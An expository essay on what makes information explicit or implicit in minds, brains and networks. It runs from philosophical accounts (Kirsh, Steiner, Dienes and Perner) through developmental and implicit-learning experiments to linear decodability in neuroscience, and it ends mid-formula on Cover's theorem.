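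Whether information is explicit also depends on how much the reader can process at once. Human vision processes many parts of an image in parallel, so a person can see at a glance that a line on a graph bends upwards, but has to work this out from a list of coordinates. Kirsh concludes that the same content may be explicit in a picture and less so in words. Practice can have a similar effect. For example, an experienced taster may recognise immediately a wine that a beginner cannot.

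In a 2003 summary of his view, Kirsh says that information may be so hard to recover that the system need not represent it at all, even implicitly. On Dennett's account, by contrast, every remote consequence of a stored formula is implicit. Kirsh's account allows one to say that an encrypted file does not represent its contents for a reader who has no key and no realistic way to break the cipher.

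### Is constant time too strict?

The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley, in a 1995 reply to Kirsh, denied that the ordinary use of "explicit" is seriously confused or inconsistent. He argued that the constant-time criterion is far too strict because it excludes virtually every sentence of natural language. Longer sentences take longer to read, and sentences have no maximum length. Yet a sign that reads "The bridge is closed" seems a clear case of stating something explicitly. Hadley offered definitions meant to preserve such judgements. He also wanted to keep meaningful a debate that Kirsh's argument threatened, over whether the rules of human thought are explicit, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's school was inclined to say, or implicit in networks of connections.

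His first objection is partly right. A word can be consistent even if the properties that go together in ordinary cases don't go together in unusual ones. A contradiction arises only if someone insists that each property alone decides whether the word applies. But neuroscientists and people who study neural networks are interested in exactly those unusual cases, so they have to choose between the properties, whether or not ordinary speakers are confused.

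The objection about sentences succeeds against Kirsh's criterion as a strict definition. Kirsh could answer that the criterion applies only to symbols that fit within a reader's span of attention, as a short sign does. But a maximum sentence length also sets a maximum reading time, so every permitted sentence passes the test automatically. The criterion, which excludes too much without the limit, then excludes almost nothing, and the limit on attention alone determines which sentences count as explicit.

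Kirsh's scale avoids this problem because it has no cut-off. It can also handle the grammatical sentence "Police police police police police", which means that police who are kept in order by other police also keep police in order. Every word is familiar, but most people need considerable effort to extract the meaning. The sentence seems to make its meaning less explicit than the sign does, and a definition that classed all written sentences as explicit would miss the difference. However, a scale needs a unit of effort, and the unit has to suit the reader. Even formal measures depend on a choice about what the reader can do.

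Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, look for a position between the structural and process views. Their conditions for explicit information keep a structural requirement but let explicitness vary by degree. They criticise philosophers for neglecting psychology when discussing the subject, and support their conditions with research on learning and on how children's knowledge changes. Combining the two views has an advantage over a scale based only on how hard information is to extract, because it can deny that a network explicitly represents "cats have pointed ears" however fast it recognises cats, and still allow that "5" is more explicit than "the fifth root of 3125". But the structural requirement raises the same question that Fodor faced about which states in a brain or network count as structures.

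### Distinct states that overlap

Steiner criticises both views and tries to answer that question. He argues against Fodor that the brain probably doesn't hold stable, separate symbols like those on paper, because most neurons help represent many things. He also argues that background knowledge stored in the connections between neurons can affect behaviour without appearing as a symbol, so Fodor is wrong to think that only explicit representations can explain why a thought has its effects. The second point is stronger, because information in connections clearly influences what artificial networks do, whereas symbols could still exist at a level of description above that of single neurons, as Fodor would insist.

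In arguing against the process view, Steiner criticizes several authors besides Kirsh, including Andy Clark. Clark's *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992) builds on Kirsh's work and argues that a code can't be separated from the process that uses it. Clark measures explicitness by how easily a system can use information and in how many different ways. A 2023 essay by tsvibt similarly treats information as explicit to the extent that it combines readily with the rest of a mind. By this standard, a student who can define every term in a mathematical formula but can't draw any conclusion from it has only partly explicit knowledge.

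According to Steiner, such accounts confuse what a representation is like with what a system can do with it. He gives the example of a *module*, a part of the mind that works largely in isolation. The early stages of vision may hold a clear and distinct representation of an edge that a person can't report or use in reasoning. By Clark's standard, this representation seems not to be explicit, because the rest of the mind has so few uses for it. This is a good objection to requiring that explicit representations have many uses. It doesn't apply to a version of the process view that specifies which process reads the representation, since the edge is immediately available to the next stage of vision, even if not to speech.

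He also objects that the process view ignores the difference between information that a system *could* use now and information that it *is* using now. A sleeping person knows the capital of France, but nothing in her brain need currently stand for the answer. If ease of access were all that mattered, the fact would be explicit all the time. Steiner is right that the two conditions differ, and a neural network's connection strengths differ in the same way from its activations while it processes an input. The objection is stronger against Clark than against Kirsh, who, as Steiner reads him, still requires a distinct physical state. A process theorist can accommodate it by specifying what carries the information and at what moment.

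On Steiner's own definition, a piece of information is explicit in a system at a given time if the system has a distinct physical structure at that time whose function is to carry that information. The structure does not need clear spatial borders. The pattern for "cat" may share some neurons with the pattern for "dog" and others with the pattern for "fur", as long as no other pattern active at the same time uses exactly the same neurons. If two patterns overlap completely, the state has no single meaning, and Steiner counts neither content as explicit. By the same reasoning, information stored in connection strengths is not explicit, because the same connections store many things at once.

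This definition suits the brain better than Fodor's and keeps the distinction between stored and active information. Its weak point is the word "function". A group of neurons responds to many features of a scene, and its activity alone doesn't show which of them it has the function of carrying. Steiner says that investigators assign the meaning that best matches the role the pattern plays. To discover that role, they have to study what the rest of the system does with the pattern, which means studying its readers again. His requirement of a single meaning is also hard for a carrier like the retina to meet, because its activity is informative about brightness, position and species at once.

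### Both views applied to the two-unit code

In the two-unit code, the values of *a* and *b* are explicit on the structural view, but "same or different" is not, because no separate state stands for it. In Dennett's terms it is implicit, since the two values logically imply it. Adding the unit *d* makes it explicit. Marr's definition gives the same result, but the structural result depends on what counts as "a separate state". Pylyshyn calls rules explicit if some mapping connects the written rules with physical states of the system, and Steiner observes that Pylyshyn does not specify the kind of mapping. If one applied the same test to variables and allowed any mapping, one could pair "same" with the states 00 and 11, and "different" with 01 and 10. The original code would then make the variable explicit, as would any code that carries full information about it.

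Suppose the system presses a lever whenever the units differ. If its wiring makes it do so, the rule is tacit, since the system executes the rule but contains no symbol for it. Now suppose the system instead runs a short program that looks at *a*, then at *b*, and jumps to the instruction "press" if the values differ. Whenever the program is at that instruction, its position carries the information that the units differ, so this information is control-implicit in Cummins's sense. Yet the position, like *d*, is a physical state that matches the variable perfectly. Other processes can use *d* later, whereas the position serves only one purpose before it changes. The structural view needs some fact about use to classify the two differently.

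The code also has a counterpart to the rigidity assumption. If *a* were always 1 in a system's surroundings, the system could detect a difference by reading only *b* and pressing the lever when *b* is 0. It would make no mistakes, although it never read *a* and contained no symbol for the fact that *a* is 1. If the surroundings changed so that *a* was 0 half the time, independently of *b*, the unchanged system would be right only half the time.

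On the process view, the answer varies with the reader even when the carrier stays the same:

| What the system contains | Is there a separate state for "same or different"? | Can the reader use it at once? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b*, with a reader that compares them in one step | No | Yes |
| *a* and *b*, with a reader that takes one unit at a time | No | No, it needs extra steps |
| *d*, with a reader connected to it | Yes | Yes |
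| *d*, with no connection to the reader | Yes | No |

The constant-time criterion can't separate the first two rows, because the code always has two units and even the slower reader needs only a fixed number of steps. To apply the criterion, we have to enlarge the code, for example to 1,000 pairs of units, and ask whether the units match in every pair. A reader that checks one pair at a time may need 1,000 comparisons, and twice as many for a code twice as long. A reader with a separate comparing gate for every pair can make all the comparisons at once, but still has to combine the results. If each further gate can combine only two results, this takes 10 rounds for 1,000 pairs and 11 for 2,000. If one gate can combine any number of results, it takes one round however long the code is, and "all the same" passes Kirsh's test even though no unit stands for it.

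## Levels of explicit knowledge in psychology

The lever-pressing system has only one process that uses its information, but a person has many, and knowledge that one process can use may be useless to the others. For example, most people can tie their shoelaces in seconds but would struggle to explain how over the telephone. Developmental and cognitive psychologists therefore divide knowledge into levels of explicitness, according to what a person can do with it.

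### Representational redescription

The best-known set of levels comes from the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who noticed that children keep working on a skill after they have mastered it. They first build a procedure that works, then recode it "more analytically in a different format", as *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* summarizes it, and later recode the result again. She called this process *representational redescription*. The earlier versions survive, so a child may hold the same knowledge in several forms and use whichever suits the task.

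At level I (for "implicit"), the knowledge exists only inside a procedure. For example, a beginning pianist may be able to play a piece only from the start. She can play the middle section when she reaches it, but she can't start there or use a phrase from it in another piece.

At level E1, the mind has copied part of the knowledge into a less detailed form that other processes can use, but the person is not conscious of it and cannot put it into words. In Karmiloff-Smith's example, a child redescribes a zebra as a striped animal, which loses most of what a zebra looks like but lets the child connect it with a zebra crossing. At E2, the person is conscious of the knowledge but still cannot put it into words. She might, for example, be able to sketch a route that she could not describe. At E3, she can also express the knowledge in words.

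### Balancing blocks and drawing impossible people

In the mid-1970s Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder asked children between about four and nine to balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks balanced at their midpoint. Others had a weight at one end, visible or hidden inside, and balanced off-centre. Four- and five-year-olds generally succeeded with both kinds. They put a block down, felt which way it tipped and shifted it until it stayed. Six- and seven-year-olds did worse. They placed every block at its midpoint, and when a weighted one fell they tried the midpoint again, more carefully, before setting the block aside as impossible to balance. By eight or nine, children allowed for the weight and succeeded again, so success plotted against age forms a U.

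On Karmiloff-Smith's account, the youngest children have a level I procedure that treats each block as a new problem. The middle group has extracted a generalization, roughly "things balance in the middle", and relies on it so heavily that it overrides what they feel with their hands. These children still have the old procedure, since they went back to balancing by feel and succeeded when they closed their eyes.

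The errors are good evidence that these children had a rule that applied to all the blocks, but weaker evidence about where the rule came from. A child could learn from years of handling rulers, books and plates that things balance in the middle, without ever recoding a procedure for balancing blocks.

Karmiloff-Smith's 1990 drawing study tested how freely children can alter a procedure they have mastered. Children aged about four to eleven drew a house and a person, then a house and a person that do not exist. Younger children changed the size or shape of a part or left a part out. Older children also moved parts around and mixed categories, for example by giving a house wings. The parts younger children left out were usually ones they would have drawn near the end, as if they could stop the procedure early but not interrupt it in the middle. To put an arm somewhere new, a child has to access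 "arm" separately from the sequence of movements that normally produces it.

Later studies support this general picture better than they support the exact levels. Karmiloff-Smith found that five-year-olds who tried to draw a person with two heads tended to add a second body. Zhi, Thomas and Robinson reported in 1997 that many young children can draw a two-headed person, especially after seeing an example. Some of the rigidity may therefore have come from children not knowing what the experimenter wanted or not thinking of an unusual idea.

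Karen Pine and David Messer gave children a similar balancing task and also asked them to explain what they were doing. They could assign most children to a level, but had to add levels to the original set. Some of the children who insisted on the midpoint could not explain why, as expected at level E1, but others said that things balance in the middle. Children can thus state an overgeneral rule while it is still causing them to fail, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which they can put their knowledge into words only at the last level.

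*Beyond representational redescription*, a commentary on the theory, objects that several of its central terms are hard to define, including "implicit information" and "behavioural success". The definition of success is important because, according to the theory, redescription follows success. The four-year-olds balanced the blocks by trial and error, and it isn't obvious that this amounts to mastering a skill.

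### The parts of a known fact

Karmiloff-Smith's levels form a sequence but do not specify what becomes more explicit at each step. Dienes and Perner (1998) argue in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge* that knowledge becomes more explicit as a person represents more of its parts.

Dienes and Perner start from ordinary speech. Someone who says "The present king of France is bald" conveys that France has a king but doesn't say so. Similarly, some parts of what a person knows have a mental state of their own, while others only have to be true for that state to count as knowledge. They call a part explicit if some internal state has the function of indicating it. The system must therefore be able to enter one state when that part holds and another when it doesn't.

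Suppose someone sees an animal and calls out "cat". She would have called out something else for a dog, so the call makes the *property* of being a cat explicit. She would have made the same call for any other cat, so it leaves implicit which *individual* has the property and the link between the two, which philosophers call *predication*. The call doesn't distinguish a real cat from one in a story, or a cat that is there now from one that was there yesterday. Dienes and Perner call these aspects *factuality* and time. The call also doesn't show that she knows this rather than guesses it (her *attitude*), or that she is the one who knows it.

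The practical consequences of these steps are easiest to see in memory. An experimenter reads out a list of words that includes "butter" and later tests what a listener can do.

| What the listener's memory represents | What it allows her to do |
|---|---|
| "butter" | Think of butter more readily when asked to name dairy products |
| "butter" as a word on that list | Deliberately use or avoid it as a word from the list, though only as an educated guess |
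| That "butter" was in fact on that list, in the past | Judge that it was there |
| That she knows this because she heard it there | Remember the experience and give it as her reason |

Larry Jacoby devised a test that shows the difference between the first two rows. He asks people to complete the beginnings of words without using any word from the list they heard. A listener whose memory contains only "butter" may write it anyway, because that memory doesn't include the fact that the word was on the list.

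Within a single representation, each level of explicitness requires the ones before it. To judge whether it is fact or fiction that this animal is a cat, a system has to represent the animal and the property of being a cat, and connect them. But a person can have two representations of the same thing, one more explicit than the other. So evidence that someone knows something explicitly doesn't show that everything they know about it is explicit.

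Marking some representations as facts is useful because a mind that treats everything it represents as true cannot suppose, doubt or check anything. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone has to keep "this is a telephone" apart from what she believes. A system that relies on procedures has the same limitation. Instead of storing the statement "all humans are mortal", it might have a procedure that adds "is mortal" to the record of every human it encounters. The procedure is faster because it doesn't search stored facts, but the system cannot consider the rule without applying it, or compare it with evidence. For similar reasons, Cummins denied that a rule of this kind counts as knowledge.

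Knowledge can also be implicit because one symbol stands for a compound of several concepts. For example, someone who knows that a man is a bachelor implicitly knows that he is male and unmarried. But if their mind represents "bachelor" with a single symbol, they will not apply a rule that males shave in the morning to him until something makes "male" explicit.

Dienes and Perner match their steps to Karmiloff-Smith's levels. Level I leaves predication implicit. E1 makes predication explicit, so that different processes can refer to the same thing, but leaves factuality implicit. E2 and E3 both require explicit factuality. Dienes and Perner partly adopt Peter Carruthers's theory of consciousness, which holds that knowledge is conscious only if its owner can form a thought about having it. Someone who represents "it is a fact that X" can easily move to "I know that X", and can usually say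 so too. This would explain why researchers never clearly demonstrated a transition from E2 to E3, and why Karmiloff-Smith merged the two in 1992. The explanation depends on the theory of consciousness, which many philosophers reject.

Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) object that this account gives implicit knowledge no role in producing behaviour. They argue that whenever knowledge affects behaviour, Dienes and Perner postulate a representation just explicit enough to produce the effect. The objection fits the "butter" example, where an explicit word form changes the listener's answer and the implicit parts have no effect. It fits the procedure about mortality less well, because that procedure changes what the system records even though no state stands for the rule.

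### When looking runs ahead of answering

The most debated evidence for levels of explicitness comes from children's understanding of false beliefs. Wendy Clements and Josef Perner told children aged about two and a half to four and a half a story in which a character leaves an object in one place and someone moves it while he is away. As the children waited for him to come back for the object, the experimenters watched where they looked, and then asked them where he would go.

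In a 1994 study, 88% of the children aged 35 months or more looked at the original place, where the character wrongly believed the object to be. But fewer than half of this age group gave that place as their answer, and most of the others chose the object's real location. Of the children younger than 35 months, 77% looked at the real location.

Action can show the same split. In a later experiment, Clements and Perner had children move a mat to where they expected the character to arrive. Children who moved it spontaneously tended to choose the correct place, while those who needed prompting chose the place where the object really was.

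Dienes and Perner suggest that the early looks depend on learned regularities, such as "people look for things where they last put them". Such an expectation can guide the child's eyes without the child representing that this particular character will go to that particular place on this occasion. Dienes and Perner support the idea with a story in which the character leaves the object in one place and asks a friend to move it to another, but the friend forgets. The character now falsely believes that the object is somewhere other than where he last saw it. Clements found that fewer children looked at the correct place than in the original story, but their spoken answers hardly changed.

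Later results are mixed. In a slightly different version of the original task, published in 2000, 71% of children aged 43 to 47 months looked mainly at the original place, but only 26% of those aged 34 to 42 months did, so this looking emerged at a later age than in the original study. Three studies of 102 three- and four-year-olds again found correct looks alongside wrong answers. The children's answers depended on their mastery of sentences such as "she thinks that it's in the box", but their looks did not.

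A simpler explanation of the looks is that children notice only that the character didn't see the move, and conclude that he doesn't know where the object is. Adding a third container that never holds the object can test this. A child who thinks only "he doesn't know" has no reason to prefer the original place to the third container. When experimenters tried this with 32 children, the children tended to look at the original place.

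Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, tested the same explanation with a different control and got a less favourable result. Eighty-one children, mostly around three or four years old, had to catch a bear in a sieve as she came down one of two slides to reach food in the box at the bottom. When the bear had seen someone move the food, 77% of the children looked first at the box that now held it. When she had seen only where the food was at first, 43% did. When she had seen neither where the food was at first nor the move, 51% did, which was not reliably different from 43%.

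The children thus distinguished a bear who had seen everything from one who had not, as in the earlier experiments, but did not clearly distinguish a bear with a false belief from one with no idea. Taken alone, the 43% is no different from chance, so these children didn't reliably expect the mistaken bear at the empty box.

Attempts to find the same ability in two-year-olds have been less successful. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked in anticipation at where a mistaken person would search. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the procedure with 160 children, with two of the original authors on the team, and found no evidence that the children anticipated the action at all. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* reports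 two more failures. The 2025 preprint *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* describes a simpler comparison, between a person who knows where something is and one who doesn't. The 703 adults clearly looked differently in the two cases, but the 521 toddlers did not. These results concern younger children than most of those in the 1994 study, so they don't refute it, but they do weaken the case that children understand belief long before they can express it.

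If Barone and colleagues are right about what guides the looks, looking depends on whether the bear saw what happened, while a correct answer requires information about where she thinks the food is. Looking and answering would then not show the same knowledge at two levels of explicitness, because a difference between two responses is evidence of two levels only if both depend on the same variable.

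### How experiments classify knowledge as implicit

Adults can report what they know, so experimenters can compare a *direct* test, which asks about the knowledge, with an *indirect* test, which measures its effect on another task. In one experiment on *priming*, the word "doctor" appears for about a hundredth of a second before a pattern covers it. People then decide whether a string of letters is a word. They recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "table", even when conditions keep them from noticing the hidden word. Dienes and Perner propose that people register only the property "doctor", without any record that a word appeared. This is enough to make "nurse" easier to process, but not enough for people to say what was on the screen.

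Priming is weaker when people first hear a word and later read it. One commentator asked how a theory based on propositions could explain this difference, since "butter" is the same word whether heard or read. Dienes and Perner allow a memory to include details of how a word looked or sounded without representing that the word occurred on a particular list. On this view, a memory can be detailed and still be implicit.

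In *blindsight*, damage to the visual cortex leaves people unable to see in part of the visual field, but they can still respond to some things there, often only if someone invites them to guess. Anthony Marcel found that one patient, G.Y., detected changes in illumination better when he responded at once than after a delay of two or eight seconds. He also did better by blinking than by saying "yes" or "no", and better when guessing than when giving a firm judgement. When guessing, he detected more of the real changes and reported fewer that hadn't happened, so he wasn't just saying "yes" more often. People with normal sight also did better with blinks and guesses when the changes were very faint.

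*Artificial grammar learning* concerns more complicated knowledge. In Arthur Reber's 1967 experiment, people memorised strings of letters without knowing that a set of rules determined the order. They were then told that the rules existed, but not what they were, and asked to judge whether new strings followed them. They were right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Dienes and Perner distinguish knowing a grammar's rules from knowing that one can judge whether strings follow them. English speakers who cannot state the rule for ordering adjectives still know that they can tell a good phrase from a bad one. People in grammar experiments sometimes lack this second kind of knowledge too. In a 1992 study by C. Chan, people who had only memorised strings were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, while those who had searched for rules were more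 confident when right. Other experimenters have found some link between confidence and accuracy even after memorising alone, so the result depends on the materials. But people often do better than chance on answers they call pure guesses.

Zoltan Dienes and his colleagues found in 1995 that generating random numbers as a distracting task made people's confident answers less accurate, but not the answers they considered guesses. This suggests that confidence separates two kinds of knowledge that work differently. The same researchers trained people on two grammars, for seven minutes each, and then asked them to accept only strings that followed one of the two. People showed no tendency to accept strings from the other grammar, so they could choose which knowledge to apply, although they regarded many of their answers as guesses. In this experiment, people had voluntary control over their knowledge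 without always being aware of having it, whereas a single scale of explicitness would place control and awareness together.

All these conclusions depend on a fair test of awareness. In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St. John proposed two requirements for one. Under their *information criterion*, the test must cover the information that produces the person's performance. Suppose a woman sorts strings by noticing that T often follows M. If an experimenter asks her to state the grammar, she will fail, and he may conclude that her knowledge is unconscious even though she could have told him about M and T. Under their *sensitivity criterion*, the test must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Asking people to write down everything they noticed often fails this requirement, because they no longer have the strings in front of them as reminders.

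Shanks and St. John concluded that most claimed demonstrations of unconscious learning fail one criterion or the other. Reingold and Merikle suggest a way to answer the objection about sensitivity. Experimenters can look for cases where the indirect test reveals more than the direct one, then check that the direct test reveals more when people are conscious of the stimulus. A direct test that was simply less sensitive would reveal less whether or not people were conscious of the stimulus.

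Psychologists usually count knowledge as explicit only if a person can put it into words. Kirsh, who measures explicitness by the computation needed to extract information, thinks this is too narrow. A dancer may remember a step but be able to convey it only by performing it. People can usually show where a sound came from much better by pointing than by describing the place. Some people can recall a telephone number only with the telephone in their hands. Kirsh would allow gestures, drawings and familiar tools as ways of expressing knowledge, which would make some supposedly implicit knowledge explicit.

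His proposal fits the dancer well, but it makes the boundary harder to draw. Pointing can be a statement about where something is or just a movement towards it. In an experiment by Bruce Bridgeman, a frame around a stationary dot moved, which made the dot appear to move the other way. The illusion misled everyone who reported the dot's position in words, but only half of those who pointed; the rest pointed accurately. Dienes and Perner predicted that nobody would be misled if told to touch the dot, and Bridgeman told them that he had confirmed this. After an eight-second delay, though, the illusion misled everyone, even when they were touching the dot.

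### Access and format

These experiments record which responses a person can base on a piece of information: a look, a blink, a guess, a considered answer or an explanation. The levels therefore mainly measure breadth of access, or how many of the person's own processes can use the information and for what purposes. Dienes and Perner's higher levels also add information. The fact that "butter" was on yesterday's list is a different variable from the word "butter", so representing it takes more than reformatting the representation of the word.

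Karmiloff-Smith claims that redescription changes the format of knowledge, but behaviour alone cannot establish this. A child might become able to talk about a rule because her mind has recoded it, or because the processes behind speech have gained access to the existing code. In *Implicit and explicit knowledge*, Hampton raises the related question of whether implicit and explicit knowledge in Dienes and Perner's theory share one representational medium or use several.

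Suppose a circuit in the two-unit code computes the comparison unit *d* and sends it only to the lever. The format is as convenient as it can be, but the system can use the answer only to press the lever, so by the standard of access the knowledge is at level I. If an engineer also connects *d* to a speech system and a planning system, access becomes much broader, but the carrier does not change.

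Conversely, a system without *d* could have separate comparing circuits for the lever, the speech system and the planning system, each connected to *a* and *b*. Every part of the system could then use "same or different", although no unit represents it. Someone who recorded only *a*, *b* and *d* could describe the format in either system but not how many processes had access to the answer.

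## Linear decodability as a definition

Neuroscientists who record from the brain can measure the activity of many neurons at once, but they rarely know which processes receive it. Many of them therefore call a variable explicit if a very simple decoder could extract it from the population's activity, whether or not the brain contains such a decoder. The decoder is linear, meaning that it multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

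### From detector neurons to populations

An early version of this idea came from research on which neurons fire when a person consciously sees something. Crick and Koch (2002), in *The problem of consciousness*, define an explicit representation as one that symbolises something without further processing. A television picture of a face, for example, makes only the coloured dots and their positions explicit. Crick and Koch argue that when a viewer sees the face, some neurons must be firing in a way that stands for the face.

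Crick and Koch (2003) made the idea easier to test. They required a small set of neurons that detect the feature, and suggested checking whether a single layer of artificial neurons gives the right answer when fed a population's activity. They wrote that such a layer could not recognise a face from the activity of the retina, but could from the relevant parts of the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They also pointed to people who can no longer recognise faces, or see colour or motion, after brain damage. These cases show that perception depends on the damaged areas, but they are weaker evidence about format, because damage removes an area's information whatever its format.

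A population can pass the single-layer test without containing any detectors, since an artificial neuron can add up small contributions from hundreds of others. DiCarlo and Cox in effect used this test without requiring detectors. They simulated 500 neurons like those of the inferior temporal cortex. Each preferred one of two faces to some degree, but its response fell as the face moved away from a particular pose, size or position. A flat boundary still separated the population's responses to the two faces, and those responses also retained information about pose. In another simulation, idealised neurons whose responses did not depend on pose separated the faces equally well but lost all other information about the image.

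Later definitions refer directly to the weighted sum. DiCarlo and colleagues use "more explicit" to mean available to decoding by simple weighted summation. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, in *Representational geometry*, define a property as explicit if downstream neurons (those that receive the population's output) can read it immediately, for example through a linear combination of the activities. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, are a little more cautious, treating linear decodability as a sign that a downstream neuron could read the information. They add that researchers sometimes call such information explicit.

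### A weighted sum and a threshold

Suppose an investigator records n neurons, with firing rates x₁ to xₙ, while an animal looks at pictures of cats and dogs. A linear decoder answers "cat" if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

and "dog" otherwise. The investigator uses one set of recordings to choose the weights w and the threshold θ, and a separate set to test the decoder. For a variable with many possible values, such as an object's position, the weighted sum itself can serve as the estimate.

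With two neurons, each response is a point on a graph whose axes are the two firing rates. The points where the weighted sum equals the threshold θ form a straight line. The weights set the line's direction, and changing θ moves the line without turning it. With three neurons the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a *hyperplane*, the equivalent flat boundary in higher dimensions. A variable with two values is *linearly separable* if some boundary of this kind separates all the responses for one value from all the responses for the other.

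A flat boundary puts every pattern of activity on one side into the same category, including patterns quite unlike any that a cat produces. DiCarlo and Cox argue that this need not cause many errors. They say most of those patterns never occur, because firing rates have a minimum and a maximum and neurons with common inputs can't vary independently. Their argument covers the activity that pictures evoke, but not necessarily the activity that an experimenter could produce by stimulating neurons artificially.

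### Could a single neuron do this?

The main argument for the definition is that a neuron works roughly like a linear decoder. It adds up signals that arrive through connections of different strengths and fires if the total is high enough. If a linear decoder can predict a variable, a downstream neuron could plausibly read it in a single step, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*. That single step gives Kirsh's scale of computational effort a unit that suits the brain. Some neurons also combine signals nonlinearly in their dendrites, the branches that receive input, so one neuron may extract more in a single step than a weighted sum and a threshold can.

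The argument works only if the neuron receives enough of the relevant activity. A decoder can use every neuron in a recording, but Crick and Koch note that a single type of *pyramidal cell*, the main kind of output neuron in the cortex, usually sends its information to only one or two other cortical areas. A decoder may therefore combine signals that never meet in the brain. Conversely, a neuron with thousands of inputs might easily read a variable that a decoder cannot, because a recording samples only part of the activity. In 2013, recordings typically covered at most a few hundred channels in each brain region, so Kriegeskorte and Kievit advised treating decoding results as a lower bound on the information present.

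The brain also has to find suitable weights. An investigator fits a decoder using the correct answer for every trial, whereas an animal may receive the correct answer on few trials or none. DiCarlo and Cox leave open whether the neurons that read out an object's identity have fixed connections or adapt to the task. Some weights may be hard for the brain to implement even if it can learn them. Most cells that connect one cortical area to another excite their targets, so a negative weight generally requires an inhibitory cell in between, which turns a one-step readout into two steps.

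Noise can make a weighted sum unreliable. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, point out that a population responds slightly differently each time the same stimulus appears, so a stimulus corresponds to a cloud of points. A boundary that separates the centres of two clouds may still cut through the clouds. Noise that several neurons share can do less harm, because a weighted sum can subtract it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give an example with two measurements of brain activity, where the first contains a signal and noise, and the second contains only noise that is correlated with the noise in the first. The second carries no information about the stimulus by itself, but a linear decoder gives it a large negative weight to cancel the noise in the first. A large weight is therefore poor evidence that a neuron responds to the variable.

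The brain may not contain a neuron that reads a variable in this way, even when one could. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, find linear decoding easiest to justify near the beginning and end of the chain from sensation to movement. In the motor system, for instance, the effect of cortical activity on fast movements depends on how that activity combines at the motor neurons. They see no prior reason to assume that the brain relies on linear decoders in the areas in between, which support flexible thought. The definition can still hold, since it requires only that a suitable neuron could read the variable.

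### The two-unit code, and a third unit

On paper, the four states of the two-unit code are the corners of a square. The two "same" states lie at opposite corners and the two "different" states at the others, so no straight line separates them. To prove this, suppose that a decoder correctly answers "different" whenever w₁a + w₂b > θ, and "same" otherwise. Each state then imposes a condition:

| a | b | Correct answer | Condition |
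|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | same | 0 ≤ θ |
| 0 | 1 | different | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 0 | different | w₁ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | same | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first condition means θ is not negative, so 2θ ≥ θ. Therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. A similar argument rules out a decoder that answers "same" above the threshold.

The best linear decoder classifies three of the four states correctly. For example, with both weights set to 1 and a threshold of 0.5, it outputs "different" for 01 and 10, which is correct, and also for 11, which is wrong. Its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the variable is not linearly separable. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that in real recordings, accuracy above chance but far from perfect is hard to interpret, because the errors may come from noisy and incomplete measurements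 or from the format itself. Accuracy also depends on the fitting method. *Least squares*, a common method that minimises the squared error of the weighted sum, sets both weights to zero here because neither unit alone is correlated with the variable, so the resulting decoder can only guess.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit's definition also allows readout by a *radial basis function*, a unit whose response is strongest for one pattern and weakens with distance from it. With a threshold, the unit's decision boundary is a circle instead of a line. No circle contains two opposite corners of a square and excludes the other two, so a single unit of this kind can't read out "same or different" either.

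Now add a third unit, *c*, equal to *a* times *b*. It is 1 only when *a* and *b* are both 1. Since *a* and *b* determine *c*, the three units together still carry exactly 1 bit about the variable. However, the weighted sum a + b − 2c, which equals a + b − 2ab, now gives the right answer every time:

| a | b | c | a + b − 2c | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | different |
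| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | different |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | same |

Geometrically, *c* lifts one corner of the square off the paper, so a tilted plane can separate the two pairs of corners. "Same or different" is now explicit by the standard of linear decodability, but it is still in the background by Marr's definition, because the new unit represents whether *a* and *b* are both 1. On its own, *c* carries only about 0.31 bits of information about whether they match.

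A downstream neuron that receives *a* and *b* but not *c* cannot separate the states. One that receives all three needs a negative weight for *c* and enough protection from noise. Suppose each unit's activity varies independently around its correct value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. A neuron that reads the comparison unit *d* directly, with a threshold of 0.5, is wrong about 0.6% of the time. One that reads *a* + *b* − 2*c* with the same threshold is wrong about 15% of the time, because the sum includes the noise of *a* and *b* and twice the noise of *c*. If all three units instead share the same noise, it cancels out and the neuron makes no errors.

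Linear decodability also allows a few units to make many variables explicit. Marr's definition requires a separate unit for each answer, but a linear decoder can extract the answers to six of the seven yes-or-no questions about *a* and *b* from those two units alone. Adding *c* lets it extract the seventh, whether *a* and *b* match. DiCarlo and Cox suggest that the brain benefits from extra units on a much larger scale. The first visual area of the cortex has about 100 times as many neurons as the retina has output cells, which spreads the responses out and makes flat boundaries easier to find.

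### How many labellings a plane can separate

Extra units can mislead an investigator, however, because they make it easier to separate a small set of stimuli in *any* way, including ways that mean nothing. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, analysed how many divisions are possible. Call each way of assigning P patterns to two groups a *labelling*. There are 2^P labellings, and the number that a linear decoder can reproduce is

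C(P,N) = 2 · Σ binom(P−1, k), for k from 0 to N−1

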